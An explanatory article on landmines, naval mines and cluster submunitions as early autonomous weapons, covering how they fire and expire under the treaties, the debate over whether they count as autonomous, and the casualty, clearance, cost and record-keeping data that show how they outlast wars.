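# Autonomous weapons left behind after war: what the record of landmines shows about shutdown and expiry

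## What is an emplaced autonomous weapon, and what does it mean for one to outlast a war?

Landmines, naval mines and the submunitions that cluster bombs scatter can all kill without anyone choosing the victim or the moment. A landmine lies on or near the ground until a person or vehicle sets it off, and ships set off naval mines in the same way. Submunitions are meant to explode when they land, but many don't, and these endanger whoever finds them, much as a mine would. All of these weapons can stay dangerous long after the fighting. The preamble of the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, as reprinted by the National Academies, describes severe consequences "for years after emplacement".

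Thoummy Silamphan was eight years old when he struck an American submunition while digging for bamboo shoots in northern Laos. It exploded, and he lost a hand. The bombing had stopped in 1973, before he was born. No one had targeted him, and no one could have deactivated the submunition remotely.

Armed forces now field weapons that pick their own targets using sensors and software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI). Could these weapons stay behind after a war, as mines have, and what does the record of mines show about making a weapon shut down or expire on time?

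### How a mine or a submunition comes to explode

The American M14, a small plastic antipersonnel mine from the 1950s, is among the simplest emplaced autonomous weapons. It has a shallow, dish-shaped spring under its pressure plate, with the firing pin at the spring's centre. A load of roughly ten kilograms or more snaps the dish into the opposite curve, which drives the pin into the detonator and sets off the main charge. The mine's only test for a target is this weight threshold, which is fixed at the factory. Once a soldier arms the mine, no person or circuit can check who is standing on the plate. The mine also has no battery that could run down.

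An anti-vehicle mine works on the same principle but has a stiffer mechanism that commonly takes well over a hundred kilograms to trigger. Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, calls this a rudimentary capacity to discriminate between targets. It is crude, since a loaded bus can trigger the mine just as an army truck can.

A sensor-fuzed mine puts more steps between the target and the explosion. In the magnetic type, a battery-powered sensor measures how a mass of steel disturbs the earth's magnetic field. A small circuit compares the signal with stored values and fires the charge when the match indicates a vehicle overhead. The more complex American M93 Hornet, from the 1990s, uses ground vibration and engine noise to identify the type of vehicle approaching and where it is heading. It then launches a projectile that finds the vehicle with an infrared sensor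 and fires down at it. When the battery in a sensor-fuzed mine runs out, the sensor stops working, but the explosive remains dangerous.

Some naval mines explode when a hull touches them, and others respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. A scatterable mine is a landmine delivered by aircraft, artillery or rocket instead of laid by hand.

The BLU-26, the submunition that American aircraft dropped on Laos in the greatest numbers, is a metal ball about the size of a tennis ball. Raised ribs make it spin as it falls, the spin arms the fuze, and the impact fires it. It does not select a target, because the aircrew has already chosen the area. If it spins too slowly or lands in something soft, the fuze can stop partway through its sequence, and a knock from a spade years later may set it off. Newer submunitions carry sensors that scan the ground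 for a vehicle during the fall, and they fire only if they detect a match.

### The treaties and their three words for stopping

States built the law on these weapons piece by piece. A 1907 Hague convention dealt with naval contact mines. Some of its rules require that a mine become harmless once its user loses control of it, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with protocols on particular weapons, and its Protocol II set the first restrictions on landmines. The parties tightened these in 1996 with Amended Protocol II, which regulates mines but does not ban them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines and obliges its members to clear them. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the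 United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), this treaty came about because the CCW parties could not reach consensus on a total ban. Protocol V to the CCW, adopted in 2003, covers unexploded and abandoned munitions, known as explosive remnants of war, but not mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most cluster munitions. It exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and engages a single target and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices, among other conditions.

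*Amended Protocol II* (1996) also defines three similarly named ways for a munition to expire. A *self-destruction mechanism* is an automatic device, built in or attached, that "secures the destruction of the munition", usually by blowing it up after a set time. A *self-neutralization mechanism* is built in and "renders inoperable" the munition that contains it. A *self-deactivating* munition becomes inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component" it needs to work, such as a battery.

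Only self-destruction removes the explosive. A neutralized or deactivated mine should no longer go off under a footstep, but its explosive is still in the ground. A farmer cannot tell it from a live mine, and a clearance team has to treat it as live. Self-deactivation, unlike the other two, needs no additional part to work at the right moment, because the battery runs out regardless. For this reason the protocol uses it as a back-up. Under the protocol, scatterable anti-vehicle mines should have, "to the extent feasible", an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism backed up by self-deactivation, so that the mine stops working once it no longer serves its military purpose. For scatterable antipersonnel mines the requirement is firm, and a technical annex sets the numbers. The protocol also forbids a self-deactivating mine if its anti-handling device, a part that fires when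 someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine has deactivated.

### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

The ICRC considers mines "rudimentary" autonomous weapons, except those that a soldier detonates by command. It counts as autonomous any weapon that, after a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Sensors trigger the force when what they register matches a generalized "target profile". The ICRC's list of what a sensor may register includes weight, and its definition does not require a computer. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer by ICRC adviser Davison, says mines qualify because the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, so the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

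There is a fair case against calling landmines autonomous weapons. A pressure plate is a switch that cannot search for a target, move towards one or tell one kind from another. If closing a switch counts as "selecting" a target, then a tripwire tied to a grenade is also an autonomous weapon, and the term is too broad to be useful. A pressure plate also cannot misread a crowd, which is one of the failures people worry about in weapons controlled by software.

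I would not put much weight on the objection in that form. It works well against the M14 but badly against the Hornet, which classifies vehicles and launches a munition at them, and there is no clear line between the two.

The United States Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A magnetic mine seems to meet that description, but the directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance. It gives no reason, and because the exclusion concerns only the directive's scope, it leaves open whether mines are autonomous. The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match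 the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. A mine that is still armed ten years later would break that rule if the directive covered mines. On a literal reading, an autonomous drone that crashes without exploding also falls outside the directive at that point, since it has become unexploded ordnance.

The third position is still taking shape. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2017, spent three years on a working characterization of them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It does not mention mines, and it leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

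In September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the record how to read the final wording. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the entire characterization. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for; the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. A weapon is also covered when its users have fixed only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within that category to strike. It is not covered when the users themselves have picked out the specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

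This means a government can no longer argue that a minefield is meant as an obstacle and kills only incidentally. A mine laid against "vehicles on this road" also looks like a weapon with a category of targets, not a chosen group. But the mine must still "identify" something. It is reasonable to say that a magnetic mine does so when it compares a signal with stored values, but hardly reasonable to say it of a spring under a plate. States have little incentive to settle the point because mines already have their own protocol within the CCW.

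In the same session, Ireland raised an objection about the exception for groups of targets that the users have picked out. Its delegate argued in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript that the longer a system operates, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades. This objection fits mines better than any other weapon, because in a minefield left after a war that assessment has degraded completely while the mines still work.

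People who accept the comparison with mines disagree about what it implies. The ICRC points out that most states found the 1996 restrictions in Amended Protocol II insufficient and banned antipersonnel mines a year later, and it wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Lewis treats the protocol as a model and argues for regulation, partly because autonomous weapons should pose less danger after a war. Lewis expects them to be designed with tracking and remote deactivation, making the danger of their killing people many years after deployment "almost non-existent". Lewis made this prediction while acknowledging that no fully autonomous weapon had yet been completed. The forecast depends on a working radio link and on someone still being there to send the command.

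An emplaced autonomous weapon is one that someone leaves armed and in place to engage whatever meets its firing condition, whether a spring or a trained classifier applies that condition. Nobody disputes that these weapons can act after the people who set them have left, and for expiry that matters more than what the weapons are called. Some loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area for a target and destroy themselves in striking it, come close to fitting this definition while they are in the air. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters that it detects itself.

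### Three ways of outlasting a war

A weapon can outlast its war because it still works as designed. An M14 mine in a forgotten field was designed to fire under a load, and it still does, so a reliability test would find no fault in it. Its firing condition doesn't depend on whether the war is still going on, and only an expiry mechanism or a clearance team can keep it from remaining a danger afterward.

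A weapon can also have *failed but remain explosive*, like the submunition in Laos or a mine whose self-destruction mechanism did not fire. A command to stop would be useless, because the weapon has already stopped working as its makers intended, and what remains is a charge with a fuze in an unknown condition. Better engineering can make such failures rarer. A mine that has deactivated itself correctly is a borderline case. It has not failed and is far less likely to hurt anyone, but someone still has to find it and dig it up.

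Last, a weapon, whether working or a dud, can be *abandoned with no one responsible*, meaning that nobody who knows where it lies also has the duty and the means to remove it. (Protocol V uses "abandoned" more narrowly, for munitions that a party left behind unused.) *Amended Protocol II* makes each party responsible for the mines it has used, but it places the duty to clear them "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities" on whoever controls the ground. After a lost battle or a moved border, that is often not the side that laid them. The side that laid them owes technical and material help, but only as far as the other side permits. It must also hand over its minefield records, though it may withhold them for security reasons while either army is on the other's territory. A party that loses an area by force is excused from fencing and guarding the mines there until it regains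 control. These rules are each reasonable enough in wartime, but together they allow a minefield to pass to a government that did not lay it, has no map of it and may not have the money to clear it.

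## How much do landmines and submunitions leave behind, and for how long?

Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than in any year since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The number comes from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the yearly survey that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published in November. Of these people, 1,955 died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Whether the other 44 survived is unclear. The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG).

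Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was known. Since 1999 the children's share has averaged 36%, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Children are more likely than adults to pick up an explosive on purpose, often because they mistake it for a toy.

The yearly casualty total covers weapons of very different ages. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, and both its army and the militias fighting it are still laying mines. Syria came second with 1,602, up by more than half in one year. The Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and large numbers of people then went home. Much of what injured them had already been in the ground a year earlier, when fewer people were there. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the survey, called Syria "a post-war crisis". Casualties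 depend on how many people use the land as well as how many explosives it holds, so they can rise when a war ends.

The global casualty total overstates the harm that past wars alone cause each year, because it includes casualties from mines made for current wars. In 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown by type available, improvised mines set off by their victims caused 2,077 of 6,279 casualties, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Armed groups made most of the improvised mines recently, for wars that are still going on. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, the most since 2011. No published figure separates the casualties of past wars from those of current ones.

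### How the Monitor counts, and what it misses

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research body behind these surveys, counts people killed or injured by mines of any type, cluster munition remnants or other explosive remnants. It does not count victims of shelling or air strikes. Its researchers compile cases from government reports, United Nations databases, the press and conflict trackers, and they call the total a minimum.

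Recorded casualty counts are minimums, and how far they fall below the true number depends on the sources available. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025*, released in June 2026, listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, based only on data from the UN children's agency, UNICEF. By November, with more sources, Myanmar's 2025 count had reached 1,891.

Counts can also be too high, as Nigeria shows. The June figure was 296, from a database of reported conflict events. Nigeria's treaty report gave 577, the same as a UN database. But air strikes and artillery had caused about a third of the incidents behind the UN number, and those victims don't belong in a count of mines and remnants. The true figure for Nigeria is probably between 296 and 577.

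The percentages also depend on the sources. In June, civilians were 95% of the casualties of known status. By November they were 84%, because the researchers had added records, presumably with more soldiers and fighters among them. The children's share also varies by country. In the June data it was 90% in South Sudan, 48% in Laos and 21% in Cambodia.

Where fighting continues, it may take years to get a reliable number. Loren Persi, who led the cluster munition research, made this point about Ukraine in UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025), citing Syria and Yemen, where high numbers came out only long afterwards.

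### Fresh attacks and old duds

Researchers do separate casualties of cluster munition attacks from casualties of remnants, the submunitions that failed to explode on arrival. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 through remnants, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), and 927 of the total were in Ukraine. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) records that the total rose by nearly 240% in a year, but attacks in one war made up so much of the rise that it is weak evidence about remnants. The 117 remnant casualties are a better starting point for judging what these weapons do after a war.

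By the Monitor's definition, the total of 6,929 should include those 117 people but not the 946. Adding 1,063 to 6,929 would count some people twice and include others who died in bombardments.

Cluster munition remnants can cause a small number of casualties decades after a war. Iraq recorded four cluster munition casualties in 2025, and its contamination dates mainly from two wars. American, French and British forces dropped some 20 million bomblets over Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and American and British forces used up to two million more in Iraq in 2003, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Children suffer an unusually large share of this harm, making up 42% of the people killed or injured by cluster munition remnants in 2024, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025).

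The number of duds is still growing. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Current casualty figures do not include any future casualties from duds left by these attacks.

### How much land is contaminated, and how much teams clear

At least 65 countries and other areas have, or probably have, antipersonnel mines in the ground. The previous year's survey listed 57 as contaminated, but the new one also includes suspected cases, so the difference may be due more to wording than to any spread of mines. Cluster munition remnants affect 29 countries and areas.

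Demining teams cleared 162.88 km² of mined land and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of that land. Both totals were down from 2024, when teams cleared 175.39 km² and destroyed 131,190 mines (MAG, *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2025).

These numbers come from Mine Action Review, a research project that assesses national clearance programmes, and they cover only land that teams physically cleared. The Monitor's figures are higher because it also reports land that governments *release*, or declare safe. For 2024, it reported that Mine Ban Treaty members released 1,114.82 km², 80% of it through non-technical survey, in which nobody searches the ground. Surveyors interview residents, read military records and look for craters or evidence of old accidents, and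 if they find no sign of mines, they remove the land from the list of suspected areas. For 2025, Teknisk Ukeblad gives a Monitor figure of 388.3 km² cleared in 22 member states. That is more than twice Mine Action Review's worldwide total, so the Monitor must define clearance more broadly.

By contrast, the area cleared of cluster munitions grew. Teams cleared a record 227.9 km² in 2024, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Global clearance of cluster munition remnants reaches record high* (2025), and almost 14% more in 2025. Yet they destroyed about 85,000 submunitions in 2025, down from more than 133,600.

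Some countries have finished clearance. Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, became officially free of known mines after almost thirty years, and Oman completed clearance in 2025. But 26 of the 32 Mine Ban Treaty members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025 had been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

### Laos, the Falkland Islands and Mozambique

Between 1964 and 1973 the United States dropped more than two million tonnes of bombs on Laos. They included over 270 million submunitions of 29 types, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026). Nobody knows what share failed, but the Lao government reports that it may have been as high as 30%, the basis for the usual estimate of 80 million unexploded submunitions. Submunitions affect 15 of the country's 18 provinces, and one of them, Xiengkhouang, has 60% of the contaminated land that surveyors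 have confirmed. In 2025, 52 years after the bombing stopped, teams cleared 67.32 km² and destroyed 55,808 submunitions. Laos still has no reliable estimate of how much of its land is contaminated.

The Falkland Islands' mine problem was about as easy as any country could hope for. During the 1982 war, Argentine forces laid roughly 20,000 antipersonnel mines and 5,000 anti-vehicle mines in more than a hundred minefields, and they kept records of many of them. British troops began lifting the mines soon after the war but stopped when several soldiers were injured. The authorities then fenced off the fields and put up signs. The islands had only about three thousand inhabitants and plenty of other grazing land, so clearance could wait, and the mines harmed no civilians there. Large-scale clearance started only in 2009. Teams made up mostly of Zimbabwean deminers finished it in November 2020,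 38 years after the war. For much of that time, peat and shifting sand dunes had been moving the mines away from their recorded positions.

A wealthy government with records, fences and almost no one living nearby still took 38 years to remove about 25,000 mines. It could have gone faster, but for most of those years it chose not to because the fences worked. Most contaminated countries do not have that choice. In Laos and Cambodia, people farm the dangerous land.

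Several armies laid mines in Mozambique, first in the war of independence that ended in 1974 and then in the civil war of 1977 to 1992. Early estimates ran as high as two million mines. Clearance took until September 2015, 23 years after the peace agreement, and the HALO Trust, the charity that did most of it, destroyed about 171,000 mines. The early estimates were several times too high, and they made the job look hopeless when donors were deciding how much to pay.

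### What the explosives cost the people around them

Contamination does economic damage even where it injures nobody, because people avoid the land. This damage is hard to measure because armies do not choose at random where to mine and bomb, and the places they choose may already have been richer, poorer or better connected than others.

In *Landmines and Spatial Development*, Giorgio Chiovelli, Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou studied how economic activity changed as teams cleared Mozambique's landmines. They used thousands of clearance reports to establish when each locality was cleared, and the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images as a proxy for economic activity. They then compared changes in cleared localities with changes in those not yet cleared. On average, clearance was associated with a moderate increase in light. The increase was large where teams had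 cleared roads, railways, trading centres or populous areas, and weak in thinly settled countryside.

A mined road cuts off every village that depends on it, including villages that never had a mine. The economists therefore calculated each locality's "market access", meaning how cheaply its people can reach buyers and sellers elsewhere, and recalculated it as clearance reopened the network. They found substantial gains across the economy, some of them in places with no contamination. In their simulations, the country would have gained considerably more if someone had coordinated the work and cleared the main transport routes first.

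Night-time images probably miss part of what clearance is worth in poor rural areas, because a family that gets its maize field back does not necessarily put up an electric light. The study's weak rural result is therefore poor evidence for leaving remote minefields alone.

In *Collateral Damage*, Juan Felipe Riaño and Felipe Valencia Caicedo matched American bombing records for Laos with present-day data. They found that areas where the weight of bombs dropped was one standard deviation higher had 9.3% lower GDP per person almost fifty years later. Because the bombers did not choose their targets at random, they also used distance from the Ho Chi Minh Trail (the North Vietnamese supply route) and from American air bases outside Laos to predict where bombs fell.

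A heavily bombed district lost houses, roads and people, and was also left with unexploded submunitions. The 9.3% covers the effects of all of these, not only the submunitions.

Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared Vietnamese districts in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* and found no robust lasting effect of American bombing on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. Vietnam also has a very large number of duds in the ground, so this result adds to the doubt about whether duds always make people poorer for generations. Heavy state investment after the war may have hidden a lasting effect, or recovery may be possible where a government rebuilds quickly.

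Erin Lin's *How War Changes Land*, on Cambodia, comes closest to separating the effect of unexploded bombs from that of other bomb damage. Bombs fail to explode more often in soft soil, which also tends to be fertile. Lin compared bombed land of high and low fertility and found that bombing had reduced present-day farm output and household welfare on the fertile land, which had become the least productive. Farmers there avoided digging deep or investing for the long term. This pattern would be expected from unexploded bombs but not from bomb damage alone. Fertile districts may also have had a different history under the Khmer Rouge, whose policies centred on rice, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

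The studies support a fairly confident judgement that leftover explosives harm the livelihoods of people who farm among them and of everyone who depends on a mined road. They do not yet give a reliable estimate of the loss to a whole country.

### Working out the years and the money

Laos publishes enough data to estimate how long clearance will take and what it will cost. By the end of 2025, surveyors had confirmed 2,540 km² of land contaminated by cluster munitions. Teams cleared 67.32 km² that year, and the sector's total budget was $51.7 million.

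- Time: 2,540 km² ÷ 67.32 km² a year ≈ 38 years.
- Cost per square metre: $51.7 million ÷ 67.32 million m² ≈ $0.77.
- Total cost: 2,540 million m² × $0.77 ≈ $1.95 billion.

At this pace Laos would finish in the early 2060s, some ninety years after the last bomb fell. The treaty deadline is August 2030.

All three inputs are uncertain. The budget also pays for work other than clearance, such as teaching people to recognise and avoid explosives, so $0.77 is too high for clearance alone. Work was unusually slow in 2025 because American funding was interrupted; at the 2024 rate of 71.70 km² a year, the job would take 35 years.

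The contaminated area is the least certain figure in the estimate. Surveyors added 189 km² to the confirmed total in 2025, almost three times what the teams cleared, and they have not finished surveying Xiengkhouang village by village. If the final area is twice as large, the estimate would double to about 75 years and $3.9 billion. The estimate could also be too high, because the total seems to have grown by the full 189 km², with nothing subtracted for land cleared that year, so some of the 2,540 km² may already be safe.

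The estimate of 80 million duds gives a very different answer. At 55,808 a year, destroying them all would take more than 1,400 years. Spread over 2,540 km², they would come to about 31,500 per square kilometre, but in 2025 teams found around 600 per square kilometre. Perhaps far fewer than 30% failed. Villagers, scrap-metal collectors and earlier teams have removed many over half a century, and others may lie outside the confirmed areas or deeper than teams search. Nobody knows how much of the difference each of these explains, but planners need to know the area rather than the number of duds.

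### Why searching empty ground costs almost as much

A clearance team cannot tell by looking whether a field holds a hundred mines or none. A deminer marks out a narrow lane, sweeps it with a metal detector, and stops at every signal to dig carefully from the side. Most signals come from harmless metal such as shell splinters, cartridge cases, nails and fence wire. An empty lane takes nearly as long as one with a mine in it, and the owner gets the field back only after every lane is cleared.

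Clearing a hectare (10,000 m²) costs about $7,700 at the Lao average. That comes to about $150 per submunition if the field holds fifty live ones, and $7,700 if it holds only one. Each submunition adds some cost because it has to be dug out and destroyed, usually with a demolition charge, but searching takes up most of the time.

The 2025 figures for three neighbouring countries show that the number of explosives can vary greatly even when the area is about the same. The data for Cambodia come from Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) and those for Vietnam from its *Clearing CMR Vietnam 2026* (2026). The table excludes spot tasks, in which a team destroys a single reported item.

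| Country | Land cleared (km²) | Submunitions destroyed, without spot tasks | Land cleared per submunition (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 67.32 | 40,602 | about 1,700 |
| Vietnam | 56.62 | 9,274 | about 6,100 |
| Cambodia | 65.47 | 4,834 | about 13,500 |

Cambodian teams searched eight times as much land as Lao teams for every submunition they destroyed. Some of that land may not have needed clearing, and better surveys could have shown this beforehand. The submunitions in Cambodia may also lie far apart, in which case the extra searching is unavoidable.

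The cheapest way to shorten a clearance programme is therefore to shrink the suspected area. In 2024, non-technical surveys released about 890 km² without any digging, several times the area that teams cleared that year. Good minefield maps and reliable memories of where the fighting was also reduce the suspected area. In Laos, MAG and the American contractor Tetra Tech are testing a tool that predicts where contamination is likely, so that surveyors can go there first.

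Self-destructing mines reduce the danger of a minefield more than the cost of clearing it. If nine in ten mines have destroyed themselves on schedule, the field is much less likely to kill someone. But a team still has to search all of it for the rest, at close to the full cost, unless it has other proof that they are gone.

### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

Worldwide spending on mine action, which includes clearance, risk education and help for victims, was about $1.1 billion in 2025, roughly 5% more than in 2024. But early in 2025 the United States, the largest donor, froze its foreign assistance, and some clearance programmes stalled while others closed. Ruth Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's research on funding, told UN News (2025) that the whole sector had been affected. By December programmes had shut down in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe, according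 to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). Zimbabwe had destroyed more antipersonnel mines than any other country in 2024.

Laos was less affected. A stop-work order from Washington in January 2025 halted teams during the dry season, when they usually clear the most land, and the year's clearance fell by 6%. American funding then resumed and still paid for 71% of humanitarian clearance there. Other donors partly filled the gap, and the sector's budget rose slightly, from $48.9 million to $51.7 million. The Lao authorities expect that 2026 may be worse. Help for survivors was disrupted more than clearance, because the country's main multi-year project for them closed permanently.

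Donors are also moving their money towards current wars. In 2024 Ukraine received $252.4 million, a third of all international funding, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or none. MAG reports that in 2025 funding was still concentrated in a few countries with ongoing fighting. There is a good argument for this, since people in Ukraine are living among fresh explosives and its farmland feeds other countries. But it leaves less money for places where the war is long over and the remaining job is small enough to finish. Mine Action Review judges that nine members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions could finish clearance by 2031 if they get the funding. Two of them, Afghanistan and South Sudan, lost clearance teams when American grants ended in 2025.

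## Why do these weapons outlast the intentions of those who laid them?

A mine from 1982 or a submunition from 1969 can still kill someone partly because of how it was built, and partly because people later lost track of the weapons, lost control of the ground, or preferred to leave the mines where they were. A shortage of money explains why clearance is slow, but not why the weapons are still dangerous.

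### Why old mines still work

A pressure mine has no battery to run down, so how long it works depends on its mechanical and explosive parts, mainly the striker (a spring-driven firing pin) and the detonator. Water does most of the damage to these parts, so a mine tends to last as long as its casing and seals keep water out.

In *The Exploitation of Landmines in the Falkland Islands* (2021), King, a former British bomb disposal officer, describes taking apart live mines that had lain near the islands' coast for almost 37 years. King found that every main charge could still detonate. The detonators of the Italian SB-33 antipersonnel mines looked nearly new and still worked. Some Argentine M1 anti-vehicle mines were so rusty that King could barely recognise them, but a heavy brass fuze body had protected the mechanism, and some were still fully functional. The Italian SB-81 anti-vehicle mines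 looked almost new but could not fire because their striker springs had rusted away. The findings cast doubt on earlier work on inland mines, which had suggested that all the islands' mines were close to the end of their working lives.

Climate also affects how long mines last. The *Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines* (2010), by James Madison University and King's consultancy, examined mines recovered in Cambodia and Jordan. In Cambodia's wet soil, the wooden case of every Soviet PMD-6 mine had rotted, and none of the PMN-2 mines seemed able to work. In dry Jordan, most mines were in remarkably good condition, including some from the Second World War, and the team expected the American M14s to work for many more years. The team rarely found the same type of mine in two places, so it could seldom separate the effect of climate from that of design. The Soviet PMN was an exception, and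 had survived much better in Afghanistan than in Cambodia. In the Falklands, water had entered the toughest plastic mines mainly because soldiers had not tightened the detonator plug, so whether a mine still works after three decades can also depend on how firmly a soldier closed it.

A mine that no longer works as designed may still explode. King found Israeli No. 4 mines whose fuzes had seized but whose detonators sometimes still worked, so a footstep would not set them off but rough handling might. In Cambodia, most of the Chinese Type 72 mines that the James Madison team examined had fuzes that had already been triggered. These mines had not exploded, and most of their explosive parts still seemed functional.

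Submunitions that fail to explode on impact are in a similar state, because the fall has usually armed them already and nothing in the fuze reverses that. It is uncertain how dangerous these duds remain. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Vietnam Ageing Study* (2019) disputes the common belief that old munitions grow more unstable and argues that the vast majority become safer. But its pilot study cut open a few shells, mortar bombs and aircraft bombs rather than submunitions, which are much harder to cut, so it is weak evidence about the duds that injure people in Laos.

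Weapons that need a battery eventually stop working. According to GICHD, military batteries may last for decades, while most commercial cells, which are common in improvised devices, degrade within a year or two.

### Lost records and moving mines

Armies that lay mines by hand can record the rows and spacing, but an aircrew or artillery battery that scatters them can record only an area. Many armies recorded neither. In Cambodia, fighters laid mines for some thirty years without any system or records.

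Bosnia and Herzegovina does have minefield records, but they are still incomplete. After the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, the warring parties had to give their records to United Nations forces, and they handed over about 15,000. Later collection raised the total to 19,820, of which 8,315 were still active at the end of 2025, according to the country's *Annual Article 7 Report* (2026). Surveyors still find more records when they talk to residents.

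The country had collected 70% of its minefield records by 2020, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), and about 30% of records were too inaccurate to determine the minefield's position and shape. If the 30% applies to the records collected, only about half of the minefields have a usable record (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Because half the records are missing, the suspected area is much larger than the mined area. In January 2026, Bosnia classed 774.69 km² as suspected, but Mine Action Review estimates that only about 50 km² contains mines. Another reason for the gap is that only the national mine action centre may carry out non-technical survey. Mine Action Review wants it to let the clearance organisations do so too.

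Records also have to remain readable. Bosnia still keeps its minefield data in Paradox, a database program from the 1990s that it can no longer upgrade. A project to replace it began in February 2023 and was meant to last 18 months, but in its 2026 report the government said it still expected to finish that year.

Minefield maps can also be valuable to the side that holds them. In June 2021 Azerbaijan released 15 captured Armenian soldiers in return for maps of 97,000 mines in the Agdam district, according to Caucasian Knot's *144 residents of Azerbaijan fell victim to mine explosions after autumn war* (2021). Armenia's acting prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said these were a small part of the maps Armenia had.

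The two governments have argued about the maps' quality ever since. Azerbaijan's foreign ministry says the maps are only 25% accurate and that more than 55% of recent mine explosions happened outside the areas they cover, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reports. Armenia says the maps are correct and offers to have international experts check them, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews, which calls the offer manipulation. A commentator in JAMnews' *'Azerbaijan wants to derail peace process'* doubted that Azerbaijan would agree to such a check. The explosions outside the mapped areas do not settle who is right, because they would also be expected if the maps were accurate but incomplete. The 25% figure would settle the dispute if confirmed, but nobody independent has tested it.

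Floods and landslides can make even a good minefield map wrong. In May 2014 floods affected about 800 km² of suspected mined land in Bosnia, according to ReliefWeb's *Mine situation in BiH* (2014). The national mine action centre, BHMAC (2014), reported that the river Krivaja had carried away warning signs at Olovo and that mines had surfaced in a landslide at Bosanska Krupa. At Cerika, in the north, the water moved a minefield and one mine exploded, though BHMAC recorded no injuries.

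Norwegian People's Aid, a charity then clearing mines in Bosnia, warned against exaggerating how far floods move them. Its *NPA and the flood in Bosnia-Herzegovina* reports that, in the charity's experience, mines seldom move more than a few metres unless they lie on a riverbank. The charity's surveyors put more effort into replacing lost signs. That seems the right priority, although a few metres can be enough to carry a mine out of a marked field. Korea has the same problem on a smaller scale. Yang's *Two Additional Landmines Collected in Forward Area* reports that heavy rain there in 2020 apparently washed out mines of a type that South Korea's own forces use.

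### When the army that laid them is gone

Three armies laid mines in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995, mostly between the front lines, to stop or slow the enemy. None of those armies still exists, because the country merged them into a single force in 2006, and that force now clears the mines of all three.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's Demining Commission, the civilian body in charge, accredits clearance organisations and has members representing the country's three main ethnic groups. Its term ran out in October 2019, and the government appointed no new members until the end of April 2020. Accreditations expired in the meantime, and some teams could not start the clearance season, according to the country's *Request for Extension to the Deadline for Fulfilling Obligations* (2020).

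Armenian and Azerbaijani forces in the South Caucasus faced each other along a Line of Contact about 254 km long and 5 km wide, or some 1,270 km². According to Mine Action Review, all parties mined it heavily during the three decades after 1990. A ceasefire was nominally in force for most of that time, from 1994. Azerbaijan retook the land in 2020 and 2023, and so acquired its opponent's minefields as well as its own.

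### Who gains and who pays

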